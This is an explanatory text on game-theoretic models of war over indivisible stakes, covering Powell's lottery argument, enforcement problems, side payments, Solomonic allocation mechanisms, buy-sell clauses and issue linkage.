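Sorokin and Winter prove that higher stakes also make peace less likely when each party keeps its θ private. In one of their examples, each party's θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the chance of a peaceful end is about 87 percent. If high values become more likely, raising the average θ from 1/2 to 2/3, the chance falls to about 81 percent. Each party's expected payoff also falls, from about 1.15 to 1.12, because the added risk of disaster outweighs the winner's larger gain.

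Nalebuff found that both parties do better when the payoff from conceding is closer to the payoff from winning. This is consistent with the newer example, in which a larger benefit from winning leaves both worse off. A smaller gap between the two payoffs makes it easier to concede, and raising the winner's payoff alone widens that gap.

Sorokin and Winter also find that peace becomes more likely if both parties know better how much winning is worth to them. Suppose the benefit to each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. If neither knows its own benefit, both act as if it were 5, and the chance of peace is 29 percent. If each learns its own, the chance rises to 53 percent, because a party that discovers it has little to gain will concede early, and one concession is enough to end the crisis. The worst case is when both parties hold out for an equally large prize.

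These are theorems about a model that assumes each party's potential gain is unrelated to the other's. They also rely on the same device of a vanishingly small chance that a party never concedes. If the parties were already unequal, better information for only one of them can make a disaster more likely.

### Fearon's doubts about indivisibility

All these models assume that the parties cannot create an outcome between winning everything and losing everything. Fearon thinks states usually can. He is not wholly convinced even by his own examples of indivisible issues, which are the choice of a prince for a throne and abortion in domestic politics.

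Most disputes between states involve several issues. A quarrel over a province may also involve trade, troop levels, minority rights and access to a port, and governments can make concessions on each of these separately.

States can also pay each other, as the two heirs who both want a painting can. They can link one dispute to another, too. Fearon points out that princes often bought, sold and partitioned land before the age of nationalism. In the nineteenth century, the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Threats of force made in the US Senate apparently made Napoleon more willing to sell Louisiana. In 1898, President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war, but the two countries went to war that year anyway. The possibility of a payment therefore does not guarantee a deal.

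Even if only two outcomes are possible, the parties could choose between them at random or take turns. A coin toss for the $100 object would give each person an expected $50 without the cost of a fight. Fearon cites Mafia bosses who apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among their families. Powell similarly argues that even when an issue is indivisible, there are agreements both sides prefer to fighting, and that the difficulty is getting the sides to keep them.

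Fearon accepts that states often find it hard or impossible to use any of these methods, and that many issues that lead to war may in effect be indivisible. But he looks for the cause mainly in domestic politics rather than in the issues themselves. Nationalism, for example, made it harder for leaders to trade territory as earlier rulers had done. He illustrates the change by contrasting the Congress of Vienna, which settled Europe's borders after the Napoleonic Wars, with the negotiations that followed the First World War.

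## Lotteries, and the problem of making the loser accept the result

Fearon thought a random draw was one of several devices that could create a compromise over an indivisible stake. Powell goes further, arguing that because the parties could always draw lots, there are always settlements that both prefer to fighting, even when nobody can divide the prize. If so, indivisibility alone would never explain a war, and the explanation would be whatever stops the parties from keeping to the result of the draw.

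### War compared with a coin toss

In Powell's version of the costly lottery, war destroys a fraction d of the prize and is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. Here the prize is a territory that only one state can have.

If the two states instead agree to a costless lottery that gives A the territory with the same probability p as in a war, the winner gets the territory intact. A's payoff rises to p and B's to 1 − p, so both are better off as long as fighting would destroy some of the territory's value. If the states are evenly matched (p = 0.5) and a war would destroy a fifth of the value (d = 0.2), war is worth 0.4 to each and the lottery is worth 0.5.

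The odds in the draw do not have to match the odds in the war exactly. A will accept any draw that gives it at least a 40 percent chance, and B will accept any draw that gives A at most 60 percent. Although the territory is indivisible, the parties can divide the chance of getting it as finely as they like. This restores a bargaining range of width d, the same as for a divisible prize.

Real wars are more complicated than one toss of a weighted coin, so Powell also gives a general version. However a dispute would unfold, two fully informed parties can work out how likely each is to win the prize and how much of it each one's victory would destroy. Say A would win 60 percent of the time and destroy 30 percent of the prize, while B would win 40 percent of the time and destroy 10 percent. The conflict is worth 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 to A and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 to B. A lottery with the same odds destroys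 nothing, so it is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B.

The argument also covers risk-acceptant parties, because a lottery offers them the same gamble as war without the destruction. Powell credits Fearon with this point. Fearon's original result assumed that the stakes are divisible, that neither party is risk-acceptant, and that both sides agree on the odds. Powell's version needs only the last of these.

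### The loser's choice after the draw

Suppose the two states toss a coin and A wins. B now has no claim to the territory, but it still has the same army. B's payoff is 0 if it lets A take the territory and 0.4 if it fights, so it fights. A would have done the same if it had lost, and both sides know this in advance, so the toss achieves nothing.

The same difficulty arises at other odds. An all-or-nothing stake leaves no acceptable settlement only when each side would rather fight than get nothing. The loser of a lottery gets nothing, so whenever two parties need one, the loser will refuse to honour the result unless something has changed in the meantime.

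A divisible prize does not create this problem. If the two states split the territory evenly, each holds 0.5 and expects only 0.4 from attacking, so neither needs an outsider to stop the other from attacking.

Powell compares the draw to binding arbitration. Two companies in a contract dispute will prefer an arbitrator to a court if arbitration costs less and their chances of winning are about the same in both. But if the losing company can ignore the ruling or go to court anyway, they gain little from arbitration. A court will usually enforce an arbitrator's ruling, but two states that toss a coin for a province may have nobody to enforce the result.

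### What could hold the loser to the result

An outside enforcer is the simplest remedy. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, the loser will accept the result if a third party would impose a penalty worth more than 0.4 for fighting. The third party could also promise to fight on the winner's side, which would reduce what the loser could expect from a war. Either threat has to be credible, and a third party strong enough to carry it out might want the prize for itself.

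The parties could instead each leave a bond with a neutral holder, who returns it if the depositor accepts the result and keeps it if the depositor fights. The bond must be worth more than the depositor's war payoff, which is 0.4 for two equal sides. If A has an 80 percent chance of winning a war, A must deposit more than 0.64 and B more than 0.16, because the stronger side has more to gain from breaking the deal. But parties that can raise this much money and put a price on the prize may not need a lottery, since one could buy the other out. Losing a bond will also not deter a party that would not trade the prize for any sum.

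Repeated draws can work without a third party. Suppose A and B draw lots for a new prize every year, and both know that if either fights over a result, they will fight over every later prize too. A loser who accepts the result gets nothing this year and an average of 0.5 in each later year. A loser who fights gets an average of 0.4 every year, starting now. If δ is the weight on next year's payoff, accepting is worth 0.5δ/(1 − δ) and fighting is worth 0.4/(1 − δ), so the loser accepts when δ is at least 0.8.

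In general, the loser accepts when δ ≥ 1 − d, whatever the odds. Disputes are again hardest to settle when fighting would destroy little. If a fight would destroy only 5 percent of each prize, the parties must value next year's prize at 95 percent or more of this year's.

This may be why lotteries suited the Mafia families in Fearon's example. The families could hardly ask a court to enforce the result, but there would be more construction contracts to allocate. A family that lost one draw could hope to win the next, and would risk its place in later draws if it took the contract by force. The loser of a draw for a throne or a capital city would have no later draw to wait for.

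The result may also hold if the handover weakens the loser. Imagine that the disputed territory includes the mountain passes between A and B, so whoever holds it has an advantage in any later war. Once A has moved in, B's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.15. Whether B then accepts the result depends on how the model treats the cost of fighting:

- In Powell's version, war destroys a share of the prize, so a side that fights and loses is no worse off than if it had conceded. B's war payoff is 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12, which is more than 0, so B fights. It would do so with any chance of winning above zero.
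- If each side instead pays a fixed cost of 0.2, B's war payoff is 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05, so B keeps the bargain.

Fixed costs are probably more realistic for a weak party, because the losing side in a war also loses soldiers and money.

Even with fixed costs, the handover must happen before the loser can react. If B already holds the passes when it loses the toss, it still has an even chance of winning a war. Fighting is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and leaving is worth 0, so B stays and fights. To avoid this, both sides could withdraw before the toss and let a neutral force hold the passes.

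They might hesitate to do so. Slantchev (2014) gives a reason in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, when discussing assets of this kind. A side that gives up a key military position can hold the other side to its promises only by threatening to fight, and it would now have to fight at a disadvantage. The shift in power that would make B accept the loss of the passes could also help A demand something else later.

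A draw can enforce itself if the fight would be a contest of endurance. Suppose the two players in the earlier war of attrition, who each pay $1 a day to compete for a $100 object, toss a coin to decide who quits. If the loser expects the winner to hold out forever, the loser does best to quit at once. Each player's expected gain before the toss is then $50, compared with zero in the equilibrium where both fight. This works because the loser can get the object only if the winner gives up, whereas in Powell's war the loser has a chance of taking the prize whatever the winner does. But if the loser thinks the winner has more than a 1 percent chance of quitting each day, the loser will keep fighting.

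### Why a battle can settle what a coin cannot

In Powell's basic model, B may refuse to accept losing a coin toss but has to accept losing a war, because war eliminates the loser. After losing a coin toss, B still has its whole army and can fight for the prize. War destroys part of the prize, but it leaves the loser with no means to contest the result.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev object that very few wars end this way. They argue that commitment theories do not explain how fighting solves the problem unless it destroys one of the states. Like the loser of a lottery, a defeated state that still has an army must choose between getting nothing and fighting again.

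The model with fixed costs suggests a partial answer. Suppose another round of fighting would cost B 0.2 and the battles so far have cut its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.15. B will now concede, even though it still has an army. A war can therefore end once it has made the two sides unequal enough.

Slantchev's lecture notes instead emphasise what the parties learn. Slantchev argues that, unless one side disarms or eliminates the other, a war over a truly indivisible issue can end only when one side decides that the prize is not worth more fighting. That side must have expected too much from the war at the start, so Slantchev attributes the war to excessive optimism. Indivisibility makes the war last longer, because a side has to become very pessimistic before it will give up everything.

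### Agreeing on the odds and the device

Powell's proof assumes complete information, so both sides have the same estimate of A's chance of winning. If d = 0.2 and each of two states thinks its own chance is 70 percent, each expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from a war, and no draw can give both of them a 56 percent chance. If each instead puts its own chance at 60 percent, each expects 0.48 from a war and would prefer a fair coin toss. For this value of d, some acceptable draw exists as long as the two estimates add up to no more than 125 percent.

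The same limit applies to splitting a divisible territory, so this obstacle comes more from private information than from indivisibility. But a lottery does not remove it, because each side would still have a reason to exaggerate its strength to get better odds.

Unequal odds are not necessarily a problem. *Taming Chance* (Elster, 1987), a series of lectures on making decisions by lot, describes Georgia's land lottery of 1832. Each citizen had one chance, but some groups, including orphans, veterans of the Revolutionary War and heads of families, had two.

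The parties also have to trust the device. Elster tells how Darius and his rivals agreed that the Persian empire would go to the man whose horse neighed first when they met at a certain place. Darius had his horse brought to a mare there beforehand so that it would neigh when it returned. Organisers can also get a draw wrong by accident. In the American draft lottery of 1940, which used serial numbers from 1 to 9,000, no number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws.

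Elster suggests two precautions for parties who let an outside event decide the dispute. One party can choose the event and the other can choose which result favours whom, so that neither gains from knowing more about it. They can also use a past event that neither knows about, since nobody can still influence it.

Two parties who distrust each other can even run a fair lottery themselves. Each puts a 0 or a 1 in a sealed envelope, they open the envelopes together, and A wins if the numbers match. The odds are even as long as one of them chooses at random and keeps the choice secret, whatever the other does.

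Inability to randomise could still cause conflict on its own, and a taxonomy of conflict between AI systems lists it as a cause. Two parties with a perfect enforcer could commit to the result of a draw, but they could not use Powell's solution if there were no draw that both could accept. The lack of a device is unlikely to be the usual obstacle, since a fair coin is easy to make. A law or custom that forbids a government to gamble with its territory is a more likely obstacle.

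### Refusing to leave the decision to chance

Young observes that theorists often recommend lotteries for indivisible goods but that people seldom use them, especially when the stakes are high. Young attributes this to envy and regret after the draw, and to most people's aversion to risk. Risk aversion explains why two heirs would rather sell a painting and share the money than toss a coin for it, but not why anyone would rather fight than toss a coin, because a fight is also a gamble and does more damage.

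Elster offers a different explanation. People who draw lots have to admit that they have no good reason to favour one claimant over another, which most people are reluctant to do. They prefer what Elster calls "the rituals of reason", procedures that look like reasoned choice even when reason cannot settle the matter.

*Rituals of Reason* (2025) reports two experiments on this preference. Participants chose how to allocate a reward to half of their group, using either an open lottery or a procedure that was equally unpredictable and gave them the same chance of success but involved no explicit draw. They were averse to the lottery, particularly when the alternative resembled selection by merit.

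A survey and a court decision suggest a similar attitude. Young describes an Austrian survey about where to put a hazardous waste facility, in which 62 percent of respondents said a lottery among roughly equally qualified communities would be inappropriate. When a Virginia judge tossed a coin to settle an issue in a custody case, the state's supreme court objected that this suggested courts do not decide cases on their merits.

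The participants in the experiments and the survey compared a lottery with other peaceful procedures. Their answers show that they would try one of those first, not that they would rather fight than draw lots. Two governments on the brink of war may have no other peaceful procedure left to try.

An aversion to chance could be strong enough to matter even then. Suppose each side would find losing a coin toss more humiliating than losing a war, and that this humiliation would lower its payoff by an extra s. The draw is then worth 0.5 − 0.5s to each side. If s is greater than 0.2, the draw is worth less than the 0.4 that each expects from war, so both would rather fight even if an enforcer could guarantee the result. Powell's claim that the bargaining range always exists would then be false, because it depends on the parties caring only about who gets the prize and how much the fight destroys.

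*Uncommon Ground* (2006) argues that whether territory appears indivisible depends on how the parties justify their claims to it. A government that has told its citizens a province is theirs by right would find it hard to explain why a coin toss could make it someone else's.

The loser also needs a reason to accept the result. Spiekermann (2021) argues in *Good reasons for losers* that, besides equal chances beforehand, it must be true that "the result could easily have gone the other way". This condition may conflict with Elster's advice to use a past event whose outcome the parties don't know. Such an event can give both parties equal chances as far as they know, but its outcome was already fixed when they agreed to use it.

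If people object mainly to the appearance of a lottery, the parties might do better with a procedure that is just as uncertain but gives reasons for its result, such as arbitration. Before the ruling, each side has only a chance of winning, as in a lottery. Afterwards, the loser can at least tell its supporters that someone considered their case.

### Lotteries in practice

One of the two precedents Young gives for using lotteries in international disputes is God's command in the Book of Numbers that the Israelites divide their land by lot. The Israelites were supposed to obey God's decision, and they could see the result as more than chance. Elster notes that Thomas Gataker, who wrote a treatise on lots in 1619, argued against the belief that lots reveal God's particular will. Claimants who hold that belief have an additional reason to accept losing.

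The other precedent comes from the 1947 partition, when India and Pakistan had to divide the British viceroy's twelve ceremonial carriages, six trimmed in gold and six in silver. The viceroy's aide-de-camp, Peter Howes, did not want to break up the sets, so he tossed a coin. The Indian representative called heads and won the gold carriages.

A coachman's ceremonial horn was left over. Howes considered a second toss, but the Pakistani representative was already furious and might not have tolerated losing again. Howes announced that neither country would get the horn and walked off with it.

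Both countries kept the carriages that the toss gave them, but a war would have cost far more than the carriages were worth, so the loser had no reason to start one. The toss prevented a quarrel between officials and is weak evidence that a coin could settle a dispute over a province. Even with such low stakes, Howes did not trust the loser to accept a second defeat.

Clear cases of two states drawing lots for territory they were ready to fight over are hard to find. Powell's theory would explain this, since nobody could have made the loser accept the result. But lotteries for high stakes are also rare inside countries where courts could enforce them. Divorcing parents could agree to toss a coin for custody of a child, as one of Elster's colleagues once suggested, but few do. They have other options, such as joint custody or a judge's decision, so the comparison with states is imperfect.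 It still suggests that lotteries are rare partly because people dislike leaving such decisions to chance, and not only because enforcement is weak.

### Is indivisibility a separate cause of war?

Powell concludes that war has two rationalist explanations, private information and commitment problems, and that indivisibility belongs under the second. But a 2023 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture still lists indivisible goods as a separate cause, alongside shifting power and uncertainty about the costs of war.

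For two equally strong sides whose strength does not change, the model gives four cases:

| | The parties can bind themselves | The parties cannot bind themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible prize | They settle | They settle, because half the prize is worth more than a war |
| Indivisible prize | They settle by a draw | They fight |

War occurs only when the prize is indivisible and the parties cannot commit to the result of a draw. Powell is therefore right that indivisibility alone is not enough to cause a war. But in this case the inability to commit is not enough either, since the same two parties would settle peacefully if they could divide the prize. Calling the war a commitment problem leaves out indivisibility, which is also a necessary condition.

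Powell also worries that "commitment problem" could become a "catch-all label". The term adds nothing to the theory, Powell argues, if all that different wars share is that the parties could not bind themselves. Powell responds by showing that several commitment problems share a more specific mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. In a preventive war, for example, a declining state attacks while it still has the advantage.

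A coin toss for an indivisible prize does not fit that mechanism. The loser refuses to accept the result even though the toss has not changed either side's chance of winning a war. Treating indivisibility as a commitment problem therefore adds a case without the shift in power that Powell uses to explain such problems.

Other commitment problems arise without a shift in power. Spaniel, Bils and Judd (2020), in *Stall Wars*, model a war that takes time, during which each side keeps part of the disputed good. A weak and impatient side may fight just to hold on to its share during the war. In their example, the Tamil Tigers lost their war against the Sri Lankan government but controlled territory for more than two decades. Both sides would do better if the weak side kept its share peacefully for the same period and then accepted a new division based on military strength. But when the time came,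 the weak side would fight to keep what it had.

Spaniel and colleagues see a close connection between stalling and indivisibility, which a weighted coin flip would solve if the parties could trust each other to honour the result. But they treat stalling as a distinct commitment problem that needs its own analysis. Indivisibility arguably does too, because its remedies differ from those for other commitment problems. Slowing a rising power's growth might prevent a preventive war, but it would not help two equal claimants to a throne reach a settlement.

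Part of the disagreement is about definitions. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell says that a commitment problem exists whenever every equilibrium of a game is worse for the parties than some other possible outcome. War always wastes something, so any war that two fully informed parties cannot avoid meets this definition. Indivisibility then counts as a commitment problem almost automatically. Powell acknowledges that finding commitment problems is not the hard part and that researchers need to identify the specific mechanisms behind them.

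The disagreement matters in practice when the parties dislike chance itself. If the only obstacle is that the loser would break the agreement, a reliable enforcer should allow them to settle by a draw or arbitration, even though the prize is indivisible. If they would refuse to gamble on the prize under any conditions, an enforcer would not help, and they would need a settlement that gives something to both sides.

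## Side payments and linked issues

A side payment lets both sides get something without dividing the prize. In the earlier example, two people want an object worth $100 to each of them, and each expects $30 from a fight. If A takes the object and pays B for it, B will accept $30 or more and A will pay up to $70, the same limits as if they were splitting $100 in cash.

The general version of this argument is the Coase theorem, which holds that people who can bargain freely and pay each other without limit will agree on whatever outcome is worth the most in total. In *Bargaining and War*, a survey of formal models, Baliga and Sjöström (2013) point out that the theorem seems to rule out war, because war destroys value. They explain wars by looking for conditions of the theorem that fail, such as complete information or the ability to make large enough payments.

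The theorem also implies who should hold the prize. Suppose the prize is worth $100 to A and $160 to B, each has an even chance of winning, and a fight still costs each of them $20. A now expects $30 from a fight and B expects $60.

| Who takes the object | Least the other will accept | Most the taker will pay | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 | $70 | $100 |
| B | $30 | $100 | $160 |

Either side could take the object and pay the other to prevent a fight, but both can do better if B takes it. If A took it and paid B $65, A would have $35 and B would have $65. If B took it and paid A $65, A would have $65 and B would have $95. If the object were worth more than $180 to B, B would expect more than $70 from a fight, which is more than A would be willing to pay to keep it.

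Paying the whole sum at once has the same problem as a lottery. If A hands over $50, B can keep the money and still fight for the object, for a total expected value of $80. But A can pay in instalments. Suppose the object provides $10 of benefit a year and δ is 0.9, so that holding it forever is worth $100. If A pays B $4 a year, the payments are worth $40 to B. Taking this year's $4 and then fighting would be worth only $34, so B doesn't fight. A keeps paying because the object is worth $60 to A after the payments, while a fight is worth only $30. Baliga and Sjöström prove more generally that if both sides are fully informed and nothing limits what they can pay, a series of transfers can prevent war even when neither side can bind itself to future payments.

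### Buyers who cannot raise the money

Suppose the object is again worth $100 to each side, but A has no money and B can raise only $25. B would pay up to $70 for the object. A expects $30 from a fight, so it turns down $25 and they fight, although a payment of $40 would have left both better off.

A shortage of cash can also leave the object with the side that values it less. If the object is worth $100 to A, who has plenty of money, and $160 to B, who has only $25, A can pay B $65 to give it up, and they avoid a fight.

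B could borrow the money or promise to pay later, but only if someone trusted it to pay. Nobody can force a sovereign state to repay a loan. Baliga and Sjöström therefore consider a country, South, that can pay only out of its current output. Suppose South has $20 of goods, and land worth $200 that it cannot hand over in peacetime. North has an even chance of winning both in a war that would cost it $20, so it expects to gain $90 from fighting, which is more than the $20 South can offer.

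Instalments would not help if North expected to grow weaker. They work only as long as the recipient can threaten to fight if the payments stop, and North would soon be unable to make that threat. Baliga and Sjöström count this as issue indivisibility, because no payment South can make today is better for both sides than war.

### Solomon's problem

A judge who wants to give a prize to the claimant who values it most may not know which one that is, and both claimants have a reason to say that they do. In 1989 the economists Jacob Glazer and Ching-to Albert Ma proposed a solution, using the judgment of Solomon as their example. Bag and Sabourian (2004), in *Distributing Awards Efficiently*, describe and extend it. The claimants know what the prize is worth to each of them, but the judge does not. With two claimants, the procedure has three steps:

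1. A says whether the prize is hers. If she says no, B gets it.
2. If A claims the prize, B can challenge her. If B does not, A gets it.
3. If B challenges, both pay a small fee. A then makes a bid and pays it, and B does the same. The higher bidder gets the prize, and B wins a tie.

Suppose the prize is worth $100 to A and $160 to B. B would match any bid below $160, which is more than A is willing to bid. A therefore bids nothing, B does the same, and B wins the tie. A would lose her fee, so she does better to say no at the start.

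If the prize is instead worth $160 to A and $100 to B, A can bid just over $100, which B will not match. B would only lose the fee by challenging, so A claims the prize and B does not challenge. In both cases the person who values the prize more gets it, and nobody pays anything.

*Programming and Verifying Subgame-Perfect Mechanisms* (Pauly, 2018) describes a simpler version for a painting disputed by two women. If both claim it, the first pays a small fine and the second must buy the painting at a fixed price between their two values, such as $130. Only the woman who values it more, at $160, would insist on buying at that price. But the judge has to know a figure between the two values, which the bidding version doesn't require.

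The original procedure is less reliable with more claimants. In Glazer and Ma's version for three or more people, everyone except the first claimant proposes a fee, and the first claimant gets the prize if anyone proposes zero. Bag and Sabourian show that the first claimant can therefore get the prize even if they value it least, because if the second and third claimants both propose zero, neither can change the result alone. Bag and Sabourian fix this by ignoring proposals of zero when someone proposes a positive fee, and they make other changes to deal with ties.

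These procedures also assume that the rightful owner would pay the most. Gans and Holden (2022), in *A Solomonic Solution to Ownership Disputes*, object that nothing in the biblical story supports this, and that the other woman may want the child more. Their procedure uses only the women's rankings of the outcomes. They assume that the real mother would rather see the child raised by a stranger than by the liar, and that the liar does not care who gets the child if she cannot.

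The judge first picks one woman at random, who may have to answer twice, and then asks both women who the mother is. If they agree, the judge follows their answer. If they disagree, both pay a small fine and the chosen woman answers again. If she now agrees with the other woman, the judge follows that answer and refunds the other woman's fine. If she still disagrees, a third party gets the child.

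If the real mother answers again, she will not give in, because she would rather the third party have the child than the liar. The liar would then pay her fine and still not get the child. If the liar answers again, the mother still has no reason to lie, because she would rather pay a small fine and see the third party take the child than let the liar have it. Both women therefore do best to tell the truth from the start. The procedure can fail if the liar is malicious enough to pay the fine just to keep the child from its mother, as an enemy might be.

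All of these solutions also need a judge who controls the prize and can collect fines, and two states fighting over a province rarely have one.

### Buy-sell clauses

Business partners can set up their own procedure before they fall out. Under a buy-sell clause known as a Texas shootout, either of two owners can name a price, and the other must then buy or sell at that price. Suppose A and B each own half of a firm that is worth $100 to A and $160 to B, and A names $50 for a half share. B will buy, because paying $50 to own the whole firm leaves B with $110, while selling brings in only $50.

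A was sure of getting $50 whatever B did. If B had sold, A would have paid $50 for the other half of a firm worth $100 to A. It is therefore safe for a partner to name a price equal to half of what the firm is worth to them. Doing so also gives the firm to the partner who values it more, because the other partner will buy only if the firm is worth more to them.

A could try to do better by guessing B's value. B would still buy at $79, but at $90 B would sell, leaving A with only $10 after paying for B's half. The partner who responds to the price does not face this risk, so each may prefer to let the other name the price.

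*The Texas Shootout under Uncertainty* (2022) explains this reluctance by assuming that the owners cannot put reliable probabilities on each other's valuations of the firm and so prepare for the worst. Only owners with low or high valuations then have a material reason to start the process. This reluctance can keep an owner from breaking up the firm too early for selfish reasons. In the model, more uncertainty also makes the firm more likely to go to the owner who values it most.

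The clause can still disadvantage a poorer partner. If B could raise only $25, A could name a price of $30 and B would have to sell, even though half the firm is worth far more to B. In *Partnership Dissolution with Cash-Constrained Agents*, Pommey works out the conditions under which partners with limited cash can still transfer the asset to whoever values it most.

### When neither side knows the other's value

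Glazer and Ma's procedure works because the claimants know each other's values. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an indivisible good, when either value might be the higher one. They proved that no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

- The buyer gets the good whenever it is worth more to the buyer.
- Both sides do best by reporting their values honestly.
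- Both take part voluntarily.
- No outsider contributes money.

Getting both sides to report their values honestly takes outside money. A buyer will understate its value if this lowers the price, so the price it pays must not depend on its own report. One solution is to charge the buyer the seller's value and pay the seller the buyer's value. But if the good is worth $100 to the seller and $160 to the buyer, the buyer pays $100, the seller receives $160, and an outsider has to provide the other $60. Myerson and Satterthwaite show how to calculate the smallest subsidy needed. If each value is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100, the subsidy averages about $17. Without a subsidy, some sales that would benefit both sides will not happen.

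Joint ownership can remove this obstacle. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) found in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* that a shared asset can always go to the partner who values it most, without a subsidy, as long as nobody owns too large a share. Their model assumes that each partner knows only their own value for the asset and that all the values are drawn from the same distribution. A sole owner knows they will be selling and gains by exaggerating their value, whereas an equal partner may end up buying and could overpay if they exaggerate.

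A simple auction can protect two partners who own equal shares of an asset. Each submits a bid, and the higher bidder takes the asset and pays the other half of the winning bid. A partner who values the asset at $100 can guarantee a gain of at least $50 by bidding $100. If they win, they pay $50 for something worth $100 to them. If they lose, the other partner has bid at least $100 and must pay them at least $50. *Fair Division with Money and Prices* (2022) describes a general version of this auction for several goods and any number of people.

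Cramton and colleagues apply the same idea to lotteries. If several companies have equal chances in a draw for a licence, each in effect owns an equal share of it. They would do better to pool their chances and bid among themselves, because a draw may give the licence to a company that has little use for it. Letting the winner resell the licence would not fully solve this problem, because the winner would be a sole owner.

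War, like a lottery, gives each side a chance of winning the whole stake, so two equally strong rivals are in some ways like equal partners. A side that is almost certain to win is more like a sole owner. Equally strong rivals often have the most trouble settling an all-or-nothing dispute, but they may be well placed to settle it by auction if they agree on the odds of winning a war and can enforce the payment.

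*The fiscal limits of efficient trade* (2026) proves that partners can dissolve a partnership efficiently without a subsidy, however unequal their shares, if their values come from the same distribution and they commit to a procedure before learning them. This is a reason for partners to adopt a buy-sell clause when they found a firm, and perhaps for countries to agree on how they will settle a dispute before they know how much it matters to them.

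### Offering money and asking for it

In a crisis, the parties often have no agreed procedure, and one of them has to propose a payment. *Peace Through Side Payments* (Lu, Lu and Riis, 2026) models two players who are about to enter an all-pay auction, a contest in which both pay their bids but only the higher bidder gets the prize. Each player knows their own value for the prize but not the other's. Before the contest, player 1 makes one take-it-or-leave-it proposal. In one version of the model, player 1 offers player 2 money to withdraw, and in the other, player 1 asks for money to withdraw.

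Under some conditions, player 1 can prevent the contest by offering player 2 a payment, and a range of payments will work. Player 1 offers the same sum however much it values the prize, and player 2 always accepts. But player 1 could offer slightly less, hoping that player 2 will take this as a sign of strength and settle for the smaller sum. Lu and colleagues call peace secure if neither player would gain by deviating, whatever the other might reasonably believe. They prove that an offer can never make peace secure unless player 1's value is already known.

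Player 1 can make peace secure by asking player 2 for a payment, but only if it asks for exactly the least that the prize could be worth to player 2. Suppose that amount is $100. If player 1 asked for $90, player 2 would have paid more, and if it asked for $110, player 2 might refuse. Asking for $100 can work only if the most that the prize could be worth to player 1 is above $100 and no more than $200, because a player 1 who valued it at more than $200 would rather fight. For peace to be secure, player 1's highest and lowest possible values must also be no more than $100 apart.

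Lu and colleagues contrast this with an earlier model by Charles Zheng, in which a neutral mediator proposes how to split the prize. The mediator can secure peace with a range of proposals, because it keeps none of the money and has no reason to offer either side less. When two governments distrust each other, who proposes the payment may therefore matter as well as its size.

### Linking several disputes

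A government without enough cash can pay with a concession on another issue. The political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Alan Taylor designed a procedure called adjusted winner for settling several issues together. Each party divides 100 points among the disputed items according to how much it values them. For example:

| Item | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|
| Shrine | 60 | 30 |
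| Port | 10 | 50 |
| Fishing rights | 30 | 20 |

Each item first goes to the party that gave it more points. A gets the shrine and the fishing rights, for 90 points, and B gets the port, for 50. A then gives up items until the two totals are equal, starting with the item that has the lowest ratio of A's points to B's. The ratio is 1.5 for the fishing rights and 2 for the shrine, so A starts with the fishing rights. Giving up all of them would leave A with 60 points and B with 70, so A keeps 20 percent and B gets 80 percent, which gives each of them 66 points.

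The parties never have to split more than one item, because they stop as soon as the totals are equal. Here they can divide the fishing rights with quotas, but the item they have to split could be the shrine. Suppose A gives the shrine 80 points and B gives it 50, while B values everything else more than A does. A gets the shrine, and B gets the rest, which is worth 50 points to B. They could equalize their totals only by giving B part of the shrine. They might do better to accept the unequal result. If each expects only 40 points from a war, both will prefer this settlement to war.

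Adjusted winner also depends on honest reporting. If A knows B's points in the original example, A can claim to value the shrine at 45, the port at 27 and the fishing rights at 28. This makes A's lead look smaller, so A keeps about half of the fishing rights. By the two sides' true values, A ends up with about 76 points and B with about 60.

Private information may also explain why governments often fail to link disputes at all. Fearon cites this explanation from the political scientist James Morrow, who wrote one of the few articles on the question. For instance, a government may not offer a concession on another issue because it worries that its rival will take the offer as a sign of weakness.

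Linked concessions may be more acceptable than cash when a party regards a stake as sacred, because offers of money have hardened opposition in some experiments. In 2019, India's Supreme Court awarded the holy site at Ayodhya to the Hindu side and ordered the government to give the Muslim side land elsewhere.

### Payments that lead to more demands

Paying a rival can prevent a war but encourage both sides to arm. Baliga and Sjöström model a rich country, South, and a poor one, North, which first divide their resources between weapons and consumer goods. Suppose South has 80 units of resources and North has 10, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the weapons, and the winner takes all the goods. A war would cost North 5 units and South much more. In equilibrium, North spends everything on weapons and South spends 20. North then has a one-in-three chance of capturing South's 60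 units of goods, so its expected gain from war is 15 after the cost of fighting. South pays North 15 and avoids a war, but the two countries have spent a third of their combined resources on weapons.

A payment in land can also make North stronger and help it demand more later. In a model that Baliga and Sjöström adapt from Fearon's later work, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. North makes a demand each year, and South can accept it or fight. Suppose North starts with half the land, δ is 0.9 and a war would cost South the equivalent of two years' output from the whole territory. North can then demand another 2 percent of the territory every year and take all of it in 25 years. South never fights, because each demand is small enough that accepting it is no worse than war. Baliga and Sjöström call this salami tactics. In other versions of the model, the demands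 stop before North has everything.

War can break out if one piece of land makes a large difference to military strength. Suppose North has 30 percent of the territory and an even chance of winning a war. If it controlled 40 percent, including a mountain pass, its chance would rise to 80 percent. If both sides care enough about the future, North will reject any settlement that permanently keeps it below 40 percent. South would rather fight now at even odds than give up the pass and face a much stronger rival later.

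A transfer does not always make the recipient more aggressive. Baliga and Sjöström note that it also gives the recipient more to lose in a war and less to capture. Cash is safer to transfer than strategic territory, although the recipient can spend it on weapons.

### Domestic losers and the purchase of territory

A payment may cover a country's total loss from a deal and still fail to compensate the people who bear that loss. Suppose giving up a province would cost its inhabitants $30 million, and a neighbouring country offers $50 million for it. If half the money is lost to administration and corruption, the inhabitants receive only $25 million, and a government that depends on their support may refuse the offer.

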